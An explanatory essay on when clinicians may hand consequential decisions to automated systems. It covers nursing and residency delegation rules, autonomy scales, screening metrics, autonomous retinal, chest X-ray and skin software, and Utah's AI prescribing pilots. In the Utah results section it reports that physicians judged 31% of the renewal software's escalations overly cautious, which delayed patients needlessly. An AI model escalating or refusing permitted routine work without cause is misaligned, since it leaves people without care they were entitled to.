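# When may clinicians and other professionals hand consequential decisions to automated systems?

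## What does it mean to delegate a professional decision?

To delegate a decision is to give another person or a system the power to make it, while keeping the duty to choose the delegate well, set limits and supervise. Doctors, nurses, lawyers and engineers have long worked this way. A senior surgeon lets a trainee close the wound, and a law partner sends a junior to search the records. In recent years, some of the delegates have been machines. Software now reads certain eye scans before any doctor sees them, and Utah is piloting autonomous prescribing, as Henry (2026) noted in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*.

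A consequential decision is one that can seriously affect a person's health, liberty, money or legal position. A professional may legitimately delegate such a decision if doing so is lawful, rests on adequate evidence, is transparent to the person affected and leaves someone answerable, meaning bound to explain the decision and accept the consequences if it was wrong. Whether a professional can delegate to a machine depends on exactly what is being transferred.

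### Why the law reserves some decisions

A patient with blurred vision cannot tell whether the doctor's diagnosis is right. Often she cannot tell after treatment either, because her sight may improve or worsen whether or not the treatment was right. Competition therefore drives out bad practitioners slowly, after many patients have been harmed. To prevent this, states test practitioners' knowledge in advance, through degrees, examinations and licenses, and forbid anyone without these qualifications from practicing.

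Professions require loyalty as well as knowledge, because the person who can tell whether an operation is necessary often earns money from performing it. Practitioners have a duty to put the client's interest before their own, and professions back this duty with discipline. In the United States, state and territorial medical boards license and discipline doctors (Sherman, 2026, *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*). In Britain, ten bodies regulate health professionals by law, and another public authority reviews their rulings on who is fit to practice.

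Professional authority is the right to decide, and it belongs to a named person. When complaints about the use of AI reach British regulators, they concern individuals. Patient Safety Learning (2026) counted six complaints about five doctors in the first half of 2026 at the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors. Software has no professional license that a regulator could revoke. Smith, Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AI systems are not professionally regulated individuals, and the Medical Council of New Zealand, in *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026), tells doctors that they cannot transfer their registration to an AI system. Economists have long objected that licensing also shields a profession from competition, so a law that reserves a decision for professionals is not necessarily justified.

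### Task, authority and responsibility

A clinic might photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to find those who need a specialist for diabetic retinopathy, damage that high blood sugar causes to the small vessels at the back of the eye. If a technician takes the photographs, the doctor has handed over a task but still decides whom to refer. If the doctor lets a trainee make the referrals, the authority to decide has moved as well, though the doctor still answers for the patient's care. Once a specialist takes over that care, much of the responsibility moves too. The General Medical Council's *Delegation and referral*, in force since January 2024, treats this last case as referral rather than delegation.

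Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, three Google DeepMind researchers, draw a similar line for software in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). They argue that delegating a job means assigning authority and responsibility as well as splitting the job into parts, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. Clinicians seem to expect to hand over the action but keep the responsibility. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026), Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany, and one theme they drew from the interviews was "delegating action without delegating responsibility". The interviewees were volunteers talking largely about systems they expected, so the study is evidence of how clinicians picture this arrangement, not of how it works on a ward.

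A doctor who enlarges a patient's photograph on a screen is using a tool, because she still makes every judgment herself. She is delegating if she lets software decide on referrals for adults whose photographs are sharp enough, checks a sample each week and can switch the software off. If the hospital installed the software, she does not know which patients it suits, and she cannot stop a referral, then she has lost control of the decision, even if her name is on the letter. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) identifies two ways this happens: someone else imposes the automation on the user, or the user accepts it out of ignorance.

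Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, doubts that machines act at all, which would make "delegate" the wrong word for them. He imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a button. When a part is missing, the robots redesign the car to do without it. The person who pressed the button neither foresaw nor controlled the change, yet in Calderonio's view the robots decided nothing, because they only executed a program built to adapt. Unlike a person, a machine cannot refuse when someone starts it. This is a good reason not to treat software as a colleague, but the word "delegate" is still useful because the doctor has stopped making the decision, and the referral still either goes out or doesn't.

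### How professionals delegate to people

The best-known rules come from American nursing. ANA and NCSBN's *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), a joint statement by the national nurses' association and the council of state nursing boards, sets out "five rights" that a nurse must check before handing work to an assistant:

- **Right task.** The work falls within the assistant's job description or the facility's written policies.
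- **Right circumstance.** The patient is stable. If that changes, the assistant reports it and the nurse reconsiders the delegation.
- **Right person.** The assistant has the skills, and the nurse, the employer and the assistant all share the duty of making sure of it.
- **Right directions and communication.** The nurse gives instructions specific to this patient, such as drawing no blood from the right arm. The assistant asks about anything unclear, agrees to take the work on, and changes nothing without consulting the nurse.
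- **Right supervision and evaluation.** The nurse monitors, stays available to step in, and follows up on the result.

There is a hard limit as well. A nurse may not delegate anything that calls for clinical reasoning, nursing judgment or critical decisions.

Junior doctors need to make decisions to learn their profession, so the hospitals that train them delegate decisions in steps. *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), issued by ACGME, which accredits American training programs, distinguishes three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the senior doctor is in the room or watching live. Under indirect supervision, the senior doctor is immediately available, and under oversight, the senior doctor reviews the care afterwards. First-year trainees begin under direct supervision, and the program director assesses each one against specific criteria before granting more independence.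 Trainees must know the limits of their authority and which events require them to call a senior doctor. The attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, remains ultimately responsible.

Both sets of rules require a competent delegate, a bounded task, clear instructions, supervision, and a delegator who stays answerable. Engineers' doctrine of "responsible charge" and lawyers' duty to supervise their assistants rest on the same principle. The two sets of rules differ in how much the delegator answers for, but under both, another person takes on part of the responsibility. Under the GMC's guidance, a doctor who delegates properly is accountable for the decision to delegate, the instructions, and the steps she took to keep the patient safe, but not for what the colleague then does. ANA and NCSBN leave the nurse with overall accountability for the patient and make the assistant responsible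 for the delegated activity.

### Which conditions a machine can meet

A task with clear limits is the easiest to delegate. Engineers can build software that rejects a photograph from a patient outside the permitted age range, and software has no motive to exceed its limits, as a person might. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) calls these limits a clinical operating domain, which specifies the setting, the kind of patient, the procedure, the reasons not to proceed and the period during which someone can still undo the action.

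An automated system's competence can be tested, in one respect more easily than a person's, because a developer can run thousands of cases through the software in an afternoon. But a supervisor can infer more from a human candidate's examination, because the candidate has years of general experience to apply to whatever the examiners left out. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* warns that a model may pass examination questions and still fail on local protocols or an ambiguous patient history. The article proposes extending trust to AI systems one task at a time, as hospitals do with trainees.

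Software can follow instructions, but the nursing rules also depend on a delegate who questions doubtful orders and turns down work beyond her ability. Tomašev and colleagues observe that current AI systems comply with most requests that do not trigger a safety filter, and may not readily challenge the person asking. Software can also be supervised, and its logs can be more complete than any trainee's. But fatigue limits how many automated decisions one expert can oversee, and someone has to establish that limit.

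A professional who delegates a decision to a machine can remain answerable for choosing the machine and setting its limits, but no one takes on the share of answerability that a human delegate would carry. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds that accountability also works before anything goes wrong, since people who know that their future depends on their conduct tend to take care. When an AI system fails, any consequences fall on the people who run it rather than on the system. Supervisors rely on people's tendency to take care when they decide how far to trust a trainee. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, on the training of medical physicists, lists technical skill alongside honesty about results, owning up to mistakes and knowing when to seek help.

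Neither the rules for nurses delegating to assistants nor the rules for trainee doctors fit a machine that reads retinal photographs on its own. Reading them takes judgment, which a nurse may not delegate to an assistant. The rules for trainees do allow a doctor to delegate judgment, but only to someone who is already a doctor and who shares the responsibility.

### A scale from advice to autonomy

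Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. The levels of driving automation for cars are a later example. Medicine has its own scale because the work has to be billed. *CPT Appendix S*, part of the American Medical Association's billing code set, sorts software by what its output does in the patient's care. The panel responsible for it revised it in May 2026. The table applies this scale to the retinal clinic and adds the top level of Shujaat's scale, which goes beyond Appendix S.

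| Level | What the software does with the photograph | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Marks spots that may be damage | Reads the photograph and decides |
| Augmentative | Produces a severity score | Weighs the score with other findings and decides |
| Autonomous, Level I | Reports retinopathy and recommends referral | Accepts or rejects the recommendation |
| Autonomous, Level II | Schedules the referral and alerts the doctor | Can cancel it before it goes out |
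| Autonomous, Level III | Sends referrals and recalls other patients in a year | Reviews results over many patients and can intervene |
| Full autonomy (Shujaat) | Runs the whole screening service within fixed limits | Has no routine part; the institution audits afterwards |

The AMA applies the word "autonomous" even at Level I, where the doctor still makes the decision. Nothing happens at that level until she acts, so the software is decision support, which advises a professional who then decides. At Level II, the software proceeds unless she objects, so on a busy day the referral can go out without her seeing it. For the purposes of delegation, an autonomous system is one whose output takes effect without a professional reviewing that case first, which puts the line between Levels I and II. Shujaat places the turning point on his own scale at a similar point, where software stops informing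 the clinician and starts to carry out tasks, though he presents the scale as a concept that nobody has yet validated.

A doctor can also approve the software's decision without checking it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades systems by the role left to the user, lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem at the level where the user only gives permission. A single product can also operate at two levels at once. The clinic might send every photograph the software flags as suspicious to a doctor and let the software dismiss the rest. The software is then advisory for the patients it flags and autonomous for those it sends home. For this reason, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends that developers of clinical robots report separately who sets the goals, who approves risky actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable.

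Listing a level of autonomy on a scale does not mean endorsing its use. In June 2026 the AMA, whose code set has three autonomous levels, adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes giving a system more autonomy only as evidence accumulates, with limited action under continued supervision as the maximum.

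### The basic test measures

Much of that evidence is a few figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clinic tries its software on 1,000 patients, and specialists examine each patient so that the clinic knows the true answer.

| | Software refers | Software clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has retinopathy | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

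The **base rate** is the share of patients who have the condition, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. **Sensitivity** is the share of sick patients that the software flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. **Specificity** is the share of healthy patients that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%.

The software is right about 900 patients, so its accuracy is 90%. A program that cleared everyone without looking at the photographs would also be 90% accurate, but it would miss all 100 sick patients. The base rate also affects how likely a referral is to be correct. Of the 180 patients the software refers, only half have the disease. In a population where 1% have it, the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would find 9 of the 10 sick people in every 1,000 and raise 99 false alarms. About one referral in twelve would then be correct.

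**Calibration** is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of the software's 180 referrals, 90 are correct, so it is well calibrated on them if it gives each one 50% confidence. If it gives each one 95%, it is badly overconfident, even though every number in the table stays the same. Zabolotnii and colleagues compare clinical AI to a measuring instrument, which no hospital should use before calibrating it.

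An **out-of-distribution case** is one unlike those the developers used to train and test the system. It might be a nine-year-old in a clinic whose 1,000 test patients were all adults, or a photograph from a camera that the developers never used. Shujaat gives the example of children's dental images, where growing jaws and restless patients change what the software receives. The 90% figures do not apply to such cases. The software may do just as well on them or much worse, and the clinic cannot tell which from its table.

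## Where do machines already decide without a clinician?

Software has made eye referral decisions in American clinics since 2018. In April of that year, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorized IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), a program that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs without a doctor interpreting them. In Europe, similar software reports normal chest X-rays and discharges patients with harmless skin lesions. In January 2026, Utah began testing software that renews prescriptions.

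### Eyes, chests and skin

IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices. An assistant with a few hours' training photographs both retinas, and the software instructs the office either to send the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in 12 months. The FDA authorized it for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind the authorization. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where clinic staff took the photographs for the software. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent reading center graded those. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild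 retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them. In ordinary use, the other 25 would have been sent home for a year. The software correctly cleared 556 of the 621 patients who did not have more than mild retinopathy. After correcting for having recruited extra high-risk patients, the researchers put sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%, above the minimums of 85% and 82.5% set in advance.

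IDx-DR first checks whether the photographs are too dark or blurred to read. If they are, it prompts the assistant to retake them, if necessary after drops that widen the pupil. If the new images also fail, the software gives no diagnosis and the patient goes to an eye specialist. In the trial, it reached a result for 96.1% of patients. The sensitivity and specificity were calculated only from those patients, so a clinic where many people have cataracts, which can blur the images, may refer more patients than the trial suggests.

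AI that reads retinal images for diabetic retinopathy is now common enough that the US government is rethinking how to pay for it. In July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, proposed a separate payment category for clinical software from 2027. The category would include retinal AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight in *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

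ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues a final report when it classifies a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence, and it leaves every other image to a radiologist. It gained European certification for this use in 2022. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) ran it on the X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images (99.1%) and wrongly cleared the other ten. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images, which would have spared the radiologists about 8% of their reading. About one in thirteen of its "normal" reports was therefore wrong. The study used old images, and no patient's care depended on the output.

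DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses skin lesions that family doctors have referred as possible cancers. Hospital staff take a magnified photograph, and the hospital can let the software discharge patients whose lesions it classes as benign. DERM gained European certification as an autonomous device in 2025. That May, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises Britain's health service on treatments and devices, recommended its use for three years while hospitals gather more evidence. NICE wanted more data on how DERM performs on black and brown skin. The lack of data matters more when no dermatologist sees the patient, because nobody is left to notice a melanoma the software missed.

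### How Utah's renewals work

Utah has agreed to let a company use software to renew prescriptions, a decision that depends on what the patient reports as well as on what a camera records. A 2024 state law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend the enforcement of particular state rules for a company that wants to test an AI service. Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a video-visit service, applied to test prescription renewals. The parties signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. In it, the state's licensing division agreed not to take action for unlawful conduct against Doctronic, or against the doctors whose names appear on the renewals, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The agreement does not change federal law, but the FDA has signaled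 that it does not plan to intervene, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The drug list attached to the agreement has 192 entries, most of them for long-term conditions. It includes blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and thyroid hormone. It also includes blood thinners such as apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding. The list leaves out controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or alter a treatment plan.

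A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside verification service.
2. She uploads a photograph of the prescription label or the pill bottle. The software reads the drug, the dose and the name, and checks that the name is hers.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a Utah clinician takes over the case.
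4. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that were due.
5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

The software must also escalate a case when the information conflicts, the case is complex, or the patient's condition suggests that the drug may be causing harm. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI system produced the renewal and refer it to a Doctronic physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

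Under Schedule B of the agreement, which contains Doctronic's own proposal, physician review decreases during the pilot. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

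News outlets have reported the first threshold in two ways. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gave it as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. Schedule B counts patients across all drugs, in both places where the number appears. The drug list has nine classes, so a count per class would have required physicians to check 2,250 renewals in advance. Under the actual terms, the software could begin renewing a less common drug alone when physicians have checked very few renewals of it, or none. *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, in Fierce Healthcare, described the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, but Schedule B requires full review.

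Doctronic's software is decision support in the first phase and becomes an autonomous system in the second. Schedule B lists what the company must measure before the second phase, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no minimum score.

### The first results

In its proposal, Doctronic cited a study by its own staff of 500 urgent-care video and chat visits. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. But an urgent-care doctor has to work out what is wrong with the patient, while a renewal depends on whether a treatment that someone else chose is still right. The pilot provided the first figures on renewals.

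In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time. In the remaining 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, as TechTarget reported in *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed those disputed cases and thought most of the renewals could go ahead, so at least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

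The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because only the disputed cases went to a second physician, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Second physicians might also have objected to some of the 91% of cases where the first physician agreed with the software. The second reviews do show that physicians disagree with each other about renewals, and that some of the gap between the software and the first reviewer is ordinary medical disagreement. A fairer test would send every case to two physicians who do not know what the software or the other physician decided.

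The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare, and they judged each renewal on the information the software had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug and the software failed to draw it out, the reviewer would probably have missed it too. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gave the number of cases when reporting the results, though Fierce Healthcare called the sample small. Even perfect agreement across a few hundred cases could not show how often the software makes a rare serious error. The policy office has since begun an independent review.

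Physicians thought that 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious, so about nine patients per 100 requests waited for a physician unnecessarily. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more requests. The state's policy office wrote in its data sheet that it welcomed caution in a new system and was not rushing to reduce it. That seems right while the evidence is this limited. An unnecessary escalation delays a patient, but a renewal that should have gone to a physician can cause harm, and from the second phase on no physician would see it before the patient collected the drug.

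The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says on its web page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Doctronic rated the risk from each disagreement between its software and a physician as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. Individual users and pharmacists had reported some advantages, such as service at any hour and in several languages.

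### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it had started. They argued on medical grounds that a renewal is a clinical decision, because each time somebody has to check for side effects, new interactions and reasons to stop, and consider whether the dose still suits the patient. Without that assessment, they wrote, a patient may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

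The state refused the next day. The heads of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the policy office replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal before it went out. They also said that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the software must carry out an assessment like a physician's. They promised not to start the second phase until the first had shown consistent safety. They invited the board to examine the data and comment on future proposals, but noted that the board's role is advisory.

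This addressed the call for an immediate suspension but left the board's larger objection unanswered. The state defended the pilot by pointing to the physicians, but the pilot is meant to find out whether most of their reviews can stop. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) similarly warned in a May 13 letter that human review becomes occasional in pilots designed this way. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board in June asking it to press for strong safeguards. TechTarget reported a further warning from the health law scholar Michelle Mello that once a health system has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without the same scrutiny.

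The state gave a fuller defense in a May 6 policy memo. In it, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) asked whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's medical record. Pharmacy data show which drugs a patient has collected, but a full record also includes her kidney tests, blood pressure, any new diagnosis she may not mention, and any specialist's note telling her to stop the drug. The office accepted that a decision based on the full record is easier to defend.

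But it argued that Doctronic should be compared with how renewals ordinarily happen, many of them with little information. In busy practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests and may look only briefly at each patient's recent results. Telehealth companies renew drugs for people whose records they have never seen. In Utah, a pharmacist may already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug based on the pharmacy's own records, without the prescriber's permission. Requiring full records from Doctronic would therefore hold it to a standard that several accepted ways of renewing prescriptions do not meet.

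The memo concedes the main limits of this comparison. A pharmacist talks to the patient and may remember her, and an emergency doctor can examine her. A text exchange with software offers neither. Emergency doctors also mostly treat short-term problems, while Doctronic renews drugs for chronic disease, where changes since the last visit matter most. The emergency refill is also a weak precedent because Utah caps it at 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, while Doctronic can renew for 90 days.

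The state's other main argument was access. The memo cites estimates that failure to take prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. A strict requirement for records could shut out some of the patients who would gain most. Access is a serious concern, but the 125,000 deaths include people who stop their drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness. Faster renewal would help only some of them, and the policy office had no robust measurement of how many.

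As a compromise, the office recommended requiring Doctronic to encourage the patient, on the first or second visit, to share her records or accept a free video appointment with a clinician. If she declined, she could still get her renewal, and the company would record her reason.

In defending this choice, the office reasoned that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. The same memo undercuts that reasoning by proposing new conditions for several drugs still on the list:

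| Drug | What the policy office proposed |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heart rhythm | Remove it from the list, and other drugs of its type on the same reasoning |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill, and escalate if any answer is yes; limit the first fill to 30 days; require a physician visit at about day 90, then a physician's review twice a year, with current laboratory values on file |
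| Prednisone and similar steroids | Ban automatic renewal of short, tapering courses; require a physician visit at day 60 and every quarter for long-term prednisone |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Require a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 |

Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about these drugs. Their objections led to specific proposals, though not to the suspension they wanted. The proposals support the medical board's view that some renewals need a physician's assessment. The office separately asked Doctronic to rewrite the parts of its terms of service that limited the company's liability.

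When Fierce Healthcare reported on the partnership seven months in, the policy office had set up a joint working group with the medical board. The pilot was still in its first phase, with physicians approving every renewal. The original agreement gave Doctronic 12 months from signing and allowed it to request an extension.

### The pilots of October 2026

On October 5, 2026, Utah announced three more clinical pilots. Fox 13 reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) that the state also recruited outside evaluators to assess the expected benefits of such products and how they might fail. The state makes the final decision on which companies may take part.

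Nolla Health's pilot goes further than Doctronic's, because its software can prescribe a drug the patient has never taken. The pilot covers mild to moderate acne in adults. The patient answers a medical questionnaire and photographs her face from five angles, and the software scores the acne and selects one of eight creams or gels. The agreement rules out oral drugs, including isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. It also excludes patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. Nolla must report any harm to a patient within 24 hours.

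Review again shrinks in stages, but this time Nolla must meet two requirements to move to the next stage. The software must have at least 95% agreement with the reviewing physicians and have missed no "hard stops", the cases in which a patient does not qualify for the drug and a physician must take over at once.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two physicians on each case |
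| Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Score needed to advance | None in Schedule B | 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

The Nolla figures come from Holland & Knight's account of the agreement and, for patient numbers, Entrepreneur's *Utah's Breakout Star Is an AI App That Writes Acne Prescriptions*. Nolla's chief medical adviser put the second stage at about 500 patients. The separate rule for hard stops improves on a plain agreement rate, which counts a dispute over two similar creams the same as a prescription for a pregnant woman who should not have the drug. Still, 100 patients may include very few who trigger a hard stop, and if there are only two, the software can pass by getting both right. Nolla reported agreement of more than 96% in its own tests, according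 to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*, so it entered the pilot expecting to clear the 95% mark.

Nolla opened to patients on the day of the announcement, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The pilot runs for 12 months from launch under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla's parent company (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Members of the medical licensing board helped develop this pilot but had no chance to help develop Doctronic's.

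August AI's pilot resembles Doctronic's. Its software will renew existing prescriptions for adults in stable health, starting with about 148 lower-risk drugs. It checks pharmacy data, looks for drug interactions and gaps in treatment, and screens patients for suicidal thoughts. It may not start, substitute or adjust a drug. At first, prescribers will approve renewals before they are issued, and in later phases they will review them afterwards.

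Expect Fitness will use software to plan physical therapy for women with incontinence, pelvic pain or other pelvic floor problems, often after childbirth. The software assigns a diagnosis code based on the patient's questionnaire answers and drafts a home exercise program. Licensed physical therapists will review the plans in the first phase. A wrong exercise plan will usually do less harm than a wrong drug, but this software makes a diagnosis, which Doctronic's renewal system does not.

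Both companies had signed agreements by October, but on November 2 Holland & Knight still described their services in the future tense. A further 12-month pilot covers renewals of maintenance drugs for mental health, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

Utah has not decided which clinical decisions software should never make. Margaret Busse, who heads the state's commerce department, told Fox 13 that nobody knows yet because AI's capabilities are changing quickly. She was only sure that she wanted "a human involved somewhere".

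## If the machine does better, must the professional give way?

Busse wants to keep a person involved somewhere, but that needs a reason if software makes the decision better than the person does. Millar and Kerr made this argument in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, before today's language models existed. They used the example of Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and that IBM then adapted to help doctors choose cancer drugs.

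### The argument from results

Millar and Kerr start from evidence-based medicine, the practice of choosing the treatment that the best available research supports. They argue as follows:

1. If good evidence shows that one option is the most likely to produce the best outcome, a professional ought to choose it. This is why a pharmacist recommends acetaminophen for a high fever over a less effective drug.
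2. A machine is an "expert robot" if strong evidence shows that it consistently performs a well-defined set of expert tasks with better results, on average, than the average human expert.
3. Such evidence supports letting the machine decide, just as a drug trial supports prescribing the drug.
4. A professional who keeps the decision anyway is choosing the option with worse expected results, so she has to justify keeping it.

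Millar and Kerr's argument shifts the burden of proof, but it does not show that any actual machine qualifies, because they make better results part of their definition. They also expect that people may have to stay involved at first to catch egregious errors.

A doctor might object that evidence-based medicine, on the definition Millar and Kerr quote, combines research with the clinician's own expertise, and so includes her knowledge of the patient. But if a trial compared the machine with doctors who were free to use such knowledge, the result already reflects it. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much the doctors in the trials differed from doctors at work, and in some of the best-known studies they differed a lot.

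### When there is no time to ask why

Suppose the doctor disagrees with the machine about a patient. If she has a day to examine the reasons on both sides, Millar and Kerr see little difficulty. In an emergency, she may not have time to find out why her opinion differs from the machine's. She may feel that her evidence is clearly better, but experts who disagree usually both feel that way. Only the track record separates the two opinions, and the machine's is better. If she overrides the machine and the patient recovers, Millar and Kerr call it moral luck, because she had no systematic reason to expect the good result.

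A machine might be right in 90 of 100 emergencies, and a doctor in 70. If the doctor overrides the machine whenever she disagrees, the total drops to her own 70. But if she overrides it only 12 times, correcting eight errors and spoiling four right answers, the total rises to 94. So even though the machine is right more often on average, she should have a veto if her overrides correct more errors than they introduce.

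In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' forecasts, such as which parolees would reoffend, with those of simple statistical formulas. In nearly all of them the formula did at least as well. Meehl also described an exception. A formula may give a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it, because the injury is certain, decides the matter and was not included in the formula. Meehl warned that experts who are free to make such exceptions make them too often.

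A doctor who notices that the blood sample carries another patient's name knows a decisive fact that the machine has missed. If she only feels that something is off, she may be right, but she would need a record of how such feelings turned out to know whether to trust it. Millar and Kerr accept that a person may overrule a machine that is plainly malfunctioning, though they doubt that people can reliably recognize a malfunction in the moment. They also concede that, on their view, a hospital that deferred to the machine may be able to cite the machine's track record after a bad outcome but not explain its answer.

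### The essay in JAMA

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published an essay by Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla, Vinod Khosla and Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser. They expect AI alone to outperform both doctors and doctors who use AI at five tasks: taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They think such systems will be ready for some, "maybe many", kinds of clinical work by 2030. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic built on AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

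The American Medical Association disagrees. It counts human connection and clinical judgment among the physician's responsibilities. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that physicians "have to be in the loop", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

Much of the essay's evidence comes from tests on simulated patients and written cases. In 159 consultations with actors, Google's medical chatbot AMIE chose appropriate treatment 90% of the time, compared with 37% for primary care doctors, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internists did so in 15.9% of the cases they reviewed.

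Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had a similar lead. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the case file and provides only the information requested. MAI-DxO has one model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who resists expensive tests. In one configuration, it diagnosed 80% of cases correctly at an average cost of about $2,400. The 21 human doctors averaged 20% at a cost of $2,963, and the best of them reached 41%.

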